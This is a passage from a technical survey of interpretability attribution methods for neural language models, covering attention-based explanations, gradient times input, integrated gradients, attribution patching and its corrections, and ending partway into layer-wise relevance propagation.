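Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested attention weights in a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Attention weights in the first layer had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these changes. In the other five layers, the correlation ranged from −0.11 to 0.29.

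### The debate over attention as explanation

The best-known arguments about attention concern an older and simpler design. A recurrent network reads a text word by word, carrying information forward, and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a linear classifier makes a prediction from the average.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. On IMDb film reviews, the weights had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with the effect of leaving out each word and 0.37 with gradients. The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, which suggests that much of the disagreement came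 from the recurrent network mixing information between words.

They then kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights often barely moved the output. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. They measured this difference with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. For many texts, the search found weights close to that maximum difference. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the new ones "was", and the model gave the review the same score. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis.

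Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less strict test, checking only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest and reran the classifier. Removing the top-weighted vector usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in their main model, at least 84% of the test documents in each of four datasets kept the same predicted class after either removal.

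They also removed items in ranked order until the predicted class changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. In 10 of 16 models with a mixing encoder, ranking by the gradient with respect to each attention weight needed fewer removals than ranking by the weight itself on more than half of the documents. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

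In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace gave themselves too much freedom. The classifier's output depends on the weights only through one sum,

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t,$$

where $\theta$ is the classifier's weight vector and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so there are 179 weights and a single number to preserve. If the recurrent network has spread the evidence so evenly that every $s_t$ is 2, then every possible set of weights gives 2. Jain and Wallace also searched separately for each text and bypassed the parameters that compute the weights, so they did not show that any trained model would produce the alternatives.

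Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained one. For each text, their loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b),$$

which rewards the new model $a$ for matching the predictions of the original model $b$ while moving its attention away. (TVD, the total variation distance, measures the gap between two predictions.) On IMDb, the new model classified reviews as well as the original, with an F1 accuracy score of 0.906 against 0.902, and its attention differed by an average divergence of 0.405. This is less extreme than what the search on single texts found, but it confirms that a model can keep its predictions and change its attention. The result matters for anyone who wants to train a model to meet a constraint on its attention, since here gradient descent met such a constraint with almost no change in the predictions. It may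 depend on the task, though. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks.

Two of their other tests support attention more. Making all the weights equal lowered the score on a news dataset only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the attention layer was hardly needed there and the dataset can't settle the question. They also used the original model's weights to guide a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDb, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversarially trained model. The original weights clearly pick out words informative about the label. But as with ROAR, the result describes the newly trained network rather than the original model.

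Much of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace want a faithful one, and they take the fact that very different weights can give the same output as evidence that attention does not provide it. Serrano and Smith also want faithfulness, but only about the attention layer's immediate inputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a plausible account can be useful even if others exist. They accept that their own adversarial models should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that very different weights might fall on other words that carry the same evidence, so both explanations could be correct.

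The debate has continued for transformers. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are mistaken, and that the part of the attention matrix that affects the output has a causal role on tasks that require context. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), neither side has a definitive theoretical result. For training, the relevant standard is faithfulness, and by that standard the experiments support treating a raw attention weight as weak evidence at best.

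### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema propose two ways to trace attention back to the input words. Both begin by averaging the heads in each layer into one matrix $W$. Because a layer adds its output to the existing stream, they mix $W$ with the identity matrix $I$, which represents each position keeping what it had:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I.$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the first layer to the last. Suppose "in" puts 0.6 of its attention on "is" in layer 2, and "is" puts 0.8 on "Colosseum" in layer 1. After halving, the path from "Colosseum" to "in" has a weight of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and rollout adds up the weights of all paths between the two tokens. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest total flow the pipes could carry from "Colosseum" to "in". The path above can carry 0.3, the smaller of its two capacities. Abnar and Zuidema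 estimate that doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

In the verb task, both methods agreed much better with the effect of replacing words. The table gives the average rank correlation at each layer.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
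| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The improvement nearly disappeared in a larger pretrained model, a compressed version of BERT that classifies sentiment. None of the three methods had a correlation with gradients above 0.14 in that model.

Rollout ignores the value vectors and the MLPs, and it assumes that each layer's attention adds exactly as much as the residual stream already held. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as describing how attention alone would spread information, rather than what happens to the model's internal vectors. Rollout also gives the same scores whichever output a researcher wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers. In a language model, "Colosseum" would get the same score whether the output being explained was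 "Rome" or "Paris".

Attention sinks distort rollout further in models that generate text. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and flow favor early tokens in such models, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If every position puts 60% of its attention on the first token in each layer, the share of a later position's rollout score that lies on other tokens is multiplied by 0.7 per layer. After ten layers, rollout assigns 97% of the score to the first token, which may contribute almost nothing. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared rollout and averaged attention with a method that works backward from the answer's row of the unembedding matrix. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that method was the most faithful on all three datasets tested.

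### Adding the value vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues account for the length of the value vectors by scoring each token by $\lVert \alpha_{ij} v_j \rVert$ instead of $\alpha_{ij}$. This takes little extra compute because the forward pass already produces the value vectors. They tested the scores on a German-to-English translation model by using them to match words in the two languages. In the best layer, the error rate fell from 29.8% with attention weights to 25.0% with the new scores. However, people made the reference matches, so this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

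Length alone still misses cancellation. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The output is (3, 0), because the second and third cancel, yet each of them has a length of 2. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, use the share of the output that points along each contribution:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij} v_j}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos(o_i, v_j).$$

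The three scores in the example are 1, 0 and 0. Removing the second and third tokens together would indeed change nothing, but removing only one of them would change the output by a length of 2.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the scores in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They zeroed the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens in every layer and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Raw attention gave the worst ranking, multiplying by length improved it, and including direction was best at every removal rate. Each test removed many tokens at once, which favors a score that accounts for cancellation. The comparison also left out sinks, because removing them would have distorted the results. They also argue that sinks dampen the layer's output, because their value vectors point against those of other tokens, and so are more than a harmless place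 to put spare weight.

None of these scores accounts for what later layers do with an attention layer's output, but gradients can supply that information. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each token's attention weight by the size of its gradient-times-input score, which is the token's local slope multiplied by its value. In a model that assigns billing codes to hospital records, the two scores tended to fail on different tokens, and their product was more faithful than earlier methods. Previous studies of the same task had mostly used attention alone, and none had tested whether it was faithful.

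### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, keep the raw weights but stop treating all heads alike. Their method, AT2, gives each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores token $j$ by

$$\tau_j = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h j},$$

where $a_{\ell h j}$ is the attention that the head pays to token $j$, averaged over the words of the response. Suppose two heads have coefficients of 1 and 0. A token with weights of 0.3 and 0.9 gets a score of 0.3, and a token with weights of 0.5 and 0.1 gets 0.5. Plain averaging would rank them the other way round.

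Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the coefficients to the measured effects of hiding tokens from the model. For each training text, they repeatedly hide a random subset of the tokens, half on average, from every head and record the probability that the model still gives to its original response. They then choose the coefficients that make the summed scores of the visible tokens correlate as closely as possible with these probabilities, converted to an unbounded scale. With 2,000 texts and 32 ablations of each, this takes about 64,000 forward passes per model.

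After that, AT2 scores a new text in less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of one backward pass, even when it has to recompute the attention weights, which many fast implementations don't store. The obvious alternative, fitting a separate linear model to new ablations of every text, needs at least 32 forward passes per text for similar accuracy. At that rate, AT2's savings make up for its initial computation after about 2,000 texts.

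Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by how far the response's log-probability fell after they removed the five top-scoring tokens or sentences, and by how well the scores predicted the ranking of random ablations by their effect. On summarization, question answering and reasoning tasks, AT2 performed about as well as the linear models fitted to each text, and better than gradients or averaged attention. Averaged attention was especially poor on Phi-3.5-mini, one of the three models tested. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Attention weights therefore contain much of the information needed to predict the effects of ablations, but a researcher still has to run ablations to learn the coefficients that extract it.

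The coefficients are fitted to one frozen model, and further training can change what its heads do. A developer who used AT2 scores during training would have to keep checking them against new ablations, and a full refit would take another 64,000 passes.

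## Gradient times input and attribution patching

Unlike direct logit attribution and attention weights, gradients take the later layers into account. Gradient times input uses the slope of the output to estimate the effect of removing a feature, and attribution patching uses the slope to estimate the effect of a patch. Both treat the network's response to a change as a straight line, so their accuracy depends on how much the response curves.

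### From a slope to a removal effect

Let $f(x)$ be the output. Suppose a researcher wants to know how far it would fall if one feature $x_i$ moved to its baseline $b_i$ and the other features stayed where they are. A first-order Taylor expansion extends the slope at $x$ in a straight line to the baseline:

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = b_i) \approx (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

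With a baseline of zero, the right-hand side is $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is gradient times input. One forward and one backward pass give this score for every feature. In a language model, each token enters as a vector, so its score is the sum of these products over the vector's entries.

The gradient alone predicts the effect of removing a feature less well than gradient times input, because it ignores the size of the feature's value. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the gradient as a local coefficient for each feature, and a feature with a large coefficient can have a tiny value. If $f = 3x_1 + 100x_2$, with $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 0.01$, the gradient ranks $x_2$ far above $x_1$. But setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 15, while setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by only 1. Multiplying each feature's gradient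 by its value gives exactly these numbers.

The estimate is exact whenever the output is linear in the removed feature, even if features interact. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, both features score 6, and removing either one lowers the output from 6 to 0. The scores add up to 12, so correct removal effects need not add up to the output.

### Saturation

The straight line fails badly when the function has levelled off. Take $f(x) = \tanh(4x)$, which rises steeply near zero and flattens out just below 1. At $x = 1$ the output is 0.999, and setting $x$ to 0 brings it down to 0, so the true removal effect is 0.999. The slope at $x = 1$ is

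$$f'(1) = 4\,(1 - \tanh^2 4) \approx 0.005,$$

so gradient times input gives 0.005, too small by a factor of about 186. The whole output depends on this feature, and the score is close to zero. A penalty on such scores during training could therefore reward a model for moving further into the flat region.

Saturation can also make a gradient estimate too high. The slope at the baseline, $x = 0$, is 4, so a linear estimate from there predicts that adding the feature raises the output by 4, which is four times the actual increase. Whether the estimate is too low or too high can therefore depend on which end of the curve the researcher starts from.

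### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients average the slope over the whole path from the baseline to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method and defines the score of feature $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, this is the integral of the slope from 0 to 1, which equals $\tanh 4 - \tanh 0 = 0.999$. The method recovers the full effect of removing the input because the path crosses the steep part of the curve, which the slope at $x = 1$ does not reflect.

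With several features, the scores always add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. It implies a weaker property called sensitivity, which requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and give different outputs. But completeness also means that the scores stop matching the effect of removing a single feature when features interact. For $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), both features move along the path together, so each gets a score of 3. The scores add up to the output of 6, but removing either feature alone would lower the output by 6.

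A computer approximates the integral by averaging gradients at multiple points, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. Five evenly spaced points are enough for the tanh curve if each sits in the middle of its interval. Real networks are less smooth and need more points. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a range of 20 to 300 to come within 5% of the integral, so the method takes 20 to 300 times as much compute as gradient times input.

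### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced after an unfinished project at Anthropic, applies the Taylor expansion to the activation patching effect $M(a') - M(a)$, where $a'$ is the component's activation on the other prompt:

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\nabla_a M(a).$$

Gradient times input is the special case where $a'$ is zero. In the Colosseum example, patching one head changed the logit difference by −3. Suppose the head's activation has two entries, which change by 2 and −1 between the prompts, and the slopes are −1 and 0.5. The estimate is $2 \times (-1) + (-1) \times 0.5 = -2.5$, which is reasonably close to the measured −3.

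One forward pass on each prompt gives all the differences $a' - a$, and one backward pass gives all the slopes, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of components. This matters most for small components such as neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, and exact patching would need a forward pass for each.

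Attribution patching needs an output measure $M$ whose gradient is not zero at the unpatched run. Some circuit searches measure the KL divergence between the patched model's output and the original output. This is zero when the outputs match and positive otherwise, so the unpatched run is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and attribution patching gives every component a score of zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) avoids this by using measures such as the logit difference.

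### Scoring edges

Syed and colleagues extended the method from components to the connections between them. An edge from component $u$ to component $v$ represents the part of $v$'s input that comes from $u$. Patching the edge replaces $u$'s output only in $v$'s input. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect by multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the gradient of $M$ with respect to $v$'s input, then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit.

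GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges. ACDC, the main automated alternative at the time, patched edges one at a time and deleted those with little effect, which took at least one forward pass per edge. Syed and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks where earlier researchers had worked out a circuit by hand. EAP recovered the known circuit better on two of the tasks, and ACDC did better on the third.

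EAP's estimates for individual edges were nevertheless poor. In a small model that completes Python docstrings, the estimates and the exact patching effects had an $R^2$ of only 0.27, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which suggests that EAP overestimated effects by a factor of nearly two. For the worst edges, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The effect rose quickly and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated it.

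Inaccurate estimates can still recover a good circuit, because circuit recovery uses only the order of the scores. Suppose six edges have true effects of 6, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the estimates are 3, 2, 5, 0, 0 and 0. The $R^2$ is about 0.25 and the wrong edge ranks first, but the three edges with nonzero effects still rank above the rest. The IOI scores followed roughly this pattern, with only six edges outside the known circuit scoring above 0.25 in absolute value.

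Matching the known circuits is also different from matching exact patching. If a backup head takes over when an edge is cut, a search that measures the cut exactly will discard an edge that the human researchers kept. Syed and colleagues also point out that the human circuits contain errors. Running the exact search, ACDC, on only the edges that EAP had kept still improved recovery on the docstring task. On this evidence, EAP is a good filter, which is all a circuit search needs, but the individual scores that a training penalty would use are unreliable.

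### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Researchers can catch overestimates by patching the top-ranked components exactly, but underestimates are harder to catch because those components don't rank high enough to be patched. Kramár and colleagues looked for underestimated components in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and found two common causes of underestimation.

One is saturated attention. Suppose a key gives its token a score of 6 relative to the other tokens, so the softmax assigns it a weight of 0.998. Patching the key lowers the score to −2 and the weight to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the softmax is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.02. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and use the gradient only from the weights onward:

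$$\big(\alpha_{\text{patched}} - \alpha_{\text{clean}}\big)\cdot\nabla_\alpha M.$$

Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. In the paper's tests on factual recall, it removed most of the underestimates among attention components.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 3 and the indirect effect is −2.8, so the true total is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 7%, the estimated total is about zero. Erasure and self-repair produce this kind of near-cancellation, so it is likely to be common.

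Kramár and colleagues address this problem with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates and multiplies the average by $L/(L-1)$, where $L$ is the number of layers. In the example, suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 3, blocking any other gives 0, and the scaled average is 3/11, or 0.27. This is close to 0.2 only by luck, but it puts the component on the list for exact patching.

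Attribution patching with both fixes is called AtP\*. On single pairs of prompts, it found the most important components with far fewer forward passes than exact patching in random order. Plain attribution patching also beat the other shortcuts tested, such as patching random groups of components, and lost only a little accuracy when the two prompts were unrelated text. GradDrop is the less essential fix. It needs up to $L$ extra backward passes, and averaging over many prompts also reduces cancellation, because paths that cancel on one prompt often don't on another.

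Kramár and colleagues also give a way to compute a statistical upper bound on the largest effect the method missed. They set aside the top-ranked components, patch random subsets of the rest, and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. This relies on effects being roughly additive, and takes much less compute than patching every component.

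### Integrated gradients for circuits

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) presents EAP-IG, which combines edge attribution patching (EAP) with integrated gradients. EAP-IG moves the input from the clean prompt toward the corrupted one in several steps, averages each edge's gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the edge's total change. With the usual five steps, the backward passes take five times as much compute as in EAP, regardless of how many edges the model has.

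Because every edge changes at once, each score includes a share of the interactions, as in the $x_1 x_2$ example, and this average does not converge to the effect of patching a single edge. That may help when choosing a circuit, since testing a circuit also replaces many edges at once. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than EAP on many tasks, though exact patching sometimes did better than both.

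Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared these methods on four language models. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests a circuit by replacing everything outside it with activations from a contrasting prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference, the faithfulness of circuit $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computes the area between the resulting curve and 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The table gives this distance for four of the settings.

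| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark, and EAP was close behind. Scoring whole components did much worse, partly because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges, so these circuits can't be as small.

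Exact edge patching was best on GPT-2 and much worse than its own approximation on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to implement a known IOI circuit, so they could check whether each edge was classified correctly. EAP scored 0.73 and exact patching 0.28, where guessing scores 0.5. They offer two explanations. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, which makes its averages noisier. It also measures each edge's effect with all the others intact, which may not predict the effect of changing thousands of edges together. EAP shares this second weakness, though, and a method that learns which edges to keep while many of them change at once was not the best either. The small number of examples may therefore explain more of the gap.

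So a high benchmark score is evidence that a set of edges works well together, but only weak evidence that each edge's score is accurate. Noise also affects benchmark performance. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a competition on this benchmark, report that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable scores were particularly effective.

Like activation patching, all these methods also depend on the choice of prompt pair. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops the contrasting prompt. It computes gradients with respect to the model's weights on several paraphrases of the same prompt and ranks the components by how strongly they take part in the directions the gradients share. On twelve tasks in two small models, this method matched or outperformed EAP and its variants. Relevance patching keeps the prompt pair but replaces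 the gradient with hand-designed propagation rules.

### The second-order error

Zhang and Wang study the size of the error in a single estimate. Write $\delta = a' - a$ for the change in activation and $\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$ for the attribution patching estimate. Carrying the Taylor expansion one term further gives

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta),$$

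where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation. The quadratic term measures how much the response curves in the direction of the patch. The remainder $\Phi$ is at most proportional to the cube of the patch's size, provided that the curvature itself changes smoothly along the way.

Their reliability score compares the quadratic term with the estimate:

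$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A score near 0 means that curvature hardly matters, and a score near 1 means that it could double the estimate or cancel it. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang used a threshold of 0.3 to find estimates that were off by more than 50%. The threshold caught 89% of them but flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. Across all thresholds, the score separated good estimates from bad ones with an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. The score did much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or effects, so most of its mistakes concern components that matter little.

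#### Why local curvature fails

The quadratic term depends on the whole network above the patch. Let $z$ be the input to a neuron, $h$ its activation function and $G$ everything that later layers do with the neuron's output, so that $M = G(h(z))$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2 M}{dz^2} = G''(h(z))\,h'(z)^2 + G'(h(z))\,h''(z).$$

Looking only at the neuron gives $h''$, the curvature of its activation function, but not $G''$, the combined curvature of every later softmax, normalization and MLP, or $G'$, which determines how much the neuron's own curvature affects the output. In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with $h''$ produced errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

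Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from later layers, but their results for neurons complicate this. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for patches just before the activation function and 4% for patches just after it. Both patches have the same true effect, so the activation function between them must account for most of the larger error. Its second derivative at one point can still predict the error badly, because a large patch may cross a bend somewhere else on the curve. For neurons, the simplest remedy is to score the activation after the function, as Kramár and colleagues do. Later layers are a better explanation of the error for attention heads, since Zhang and Wang patch the head's output, after the softmax.

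#### Correcting the estimate

The Hessian is far too large to write out, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$. Zhang and Wang first compute the gradient $g = \nabla_a M$ in a form they can differentiate again. The gradient of the single number $g \cdot \delta$ is the Hessian-vector product (HVP) $H\delta$, which they multiply by $\delta$ to get the quadratic term. Computing the HVP adds one backward pass.

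In the tanh example, removing the feature changes the output by −0.999, but the linear estimate is −0.005. Adding the quadratic term, −0.021, gives a corrected estimate of −0.027, which is still almost entirely wrong. The second derivative at $x = 1$ shows that the curve has begun to bend, but not how far it will fall. However, the reliability score is 4, which correctly marks the estimate as untrustworthy.

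For large patches, Zhang and Wang therefore divide the change into $K$ equal steps and apply the correction at the start of each. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. On the tanh curve, five steps give −0.952. For real models, the table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of all true effects.

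| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The five-step correction nearly eliminates the error on indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single step overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall, even five steps leave most of the error. The factual prompts replace one token with a random word from the vocabulary, which may change activations more than swapping one name for another.

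Curvature may not be the only source of the remaining error. Integrating the gradient along the path of one head's activation, with the other activations held fixed, should approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows. But on Pythia-410M, this version of integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. The lack of improvement suggests a mismatch between the estimate and the reference, such as a difference in how the two were computed.

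The correction matters most for components near the edge of a circuit. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 (counting from zero) detects repeated names in the IOI task. It ranks 7th of 144 heads by exact patching, with an effect of 0.765. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, low enough for most circuit searches to drop it. Its reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold, and the one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. In most models, correction hardly changed the overall order of the heads. But on a task where GPT-2 has to complete a year with a later one, five steps raised the share of the true top five heads that the method found from 70% to 83%. Five-step scores for edges also beat EAP and EAP-IG in five of the six settings that Zhang and Wang ran on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

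#### What the correction costs

Correcting one head by itself takes a forward pass and two backward passes, about as much compute as five forward passes. Patching that head exactly takes one. The correction therefore saves compute only if a single Hessian-vector product serves many heads at once, which is how Zhang and Wang describe it. But if $\delta$ contains the changes of all the heads, the product gives head $i$ the quantity

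$$\delta_i \cdot (H\delta)_i = \delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

Only the first term describes patching head $i$ alone. The sum describes its interactions with heads that the patch would have left unchanged. The shared product takes little compute, but it includes these unwanted terms. Isolating the correction makes it accurate but requires more compute than the measurement it approximates.

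In their comparison, applying integrated gradients separately to each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, with ten steps per head, takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, which they estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task. That is about 30 times the compute of patching every head exactly. EAP-IG avoids this extra compute by changing all activations together, but its scores then include interactions between them.

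On GPT-2, selectively correcting only the heads with a reliability score above 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. Researchers still have to compute the quadratic term to get the score, unless a rougher version is good enough for flagging heads. If there is enough compute to patch the flagged heads exactly, that is more accurate than correcting them.

### Learning the error from exact measurements

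*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) takes this approach. Each exact measurement replaces one estimate and shows how far off that estimate was. If the errors follow a pattern, a few measurements can also improve the unchecked estimates. The paper's method, Guided-AP, uses two such patterns.

On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Guided-AP divides the neurons of a layer into eight groups by the size of their estimates, measures a small sample from each, and adds the median error in the sample to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, the median shifts the other estimates by 0.02, whereas the mean would shift them by 0.116 because of one outlier. Guided-AP uses its remaining exact measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates, where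 outliers are most likely.

In Gemma-2-9B, the method exactly measured 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer. On three tasks, its average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was spent only on measuring the neurons with the largest estimates. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the reduction was 14% to 18%. The separate sample is needed because the neurons with the largest estimates are not typical of the rest. When Zhang and colleagues instead shifted the estimates by the median error of those neurons, the error on IOI nearly doubled. The correction makes the scores more accurate, but it adds little for a researcher who only wants a short list of important neurons, since both approaches already found nearly all of the top ten.

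The errors also follow a pattern across prompts, in that a component that attribution patching overestimates on one factual question tends to be overestimated on the next. Zhang and colleagues measured attention heads on a set of calibration prompts, averaged each head's error, and added that average to the head's average estimate on new prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, without exact measurements on the new prompts. They also tried a signal that takes less compute, based on Hessian-vector products in which each component's change gets a random sign so that the unwanted interaction terms cancel on average, and it reduced the error by 46%.

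Learned corrections can also make estimates worse. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. Calibration oversampled prompts where a head's estimate was large, and the head's error on those prompts may not represent its error on others. Where the correction did help, it would save more computation than calibration used only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts. That suits a long study of a frozen model, but during training the weights can change substantially over that many prompts, and the new weights may have different errors.

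## Relevance propagation and other decomposition rules

A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in the input. Relevance propagation instead divides the output's value among the units that produced it, working backward one layer at a time to the input. Each type of layer has its own rule for this division, so researchers can replace the local gradient where it is misleading.

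### Splitting a score backward

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each unit holds a share of the output, called its relevance. Suppose unit $j$ adds up its inputs as $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i$ and has relevance $R_j$. The basic rule gives each input the same fraction of $R_j$ that it supplied of $z_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

The fractions for each unit add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. In practice, a small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator prevents division by zero.

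Take a network with inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero:

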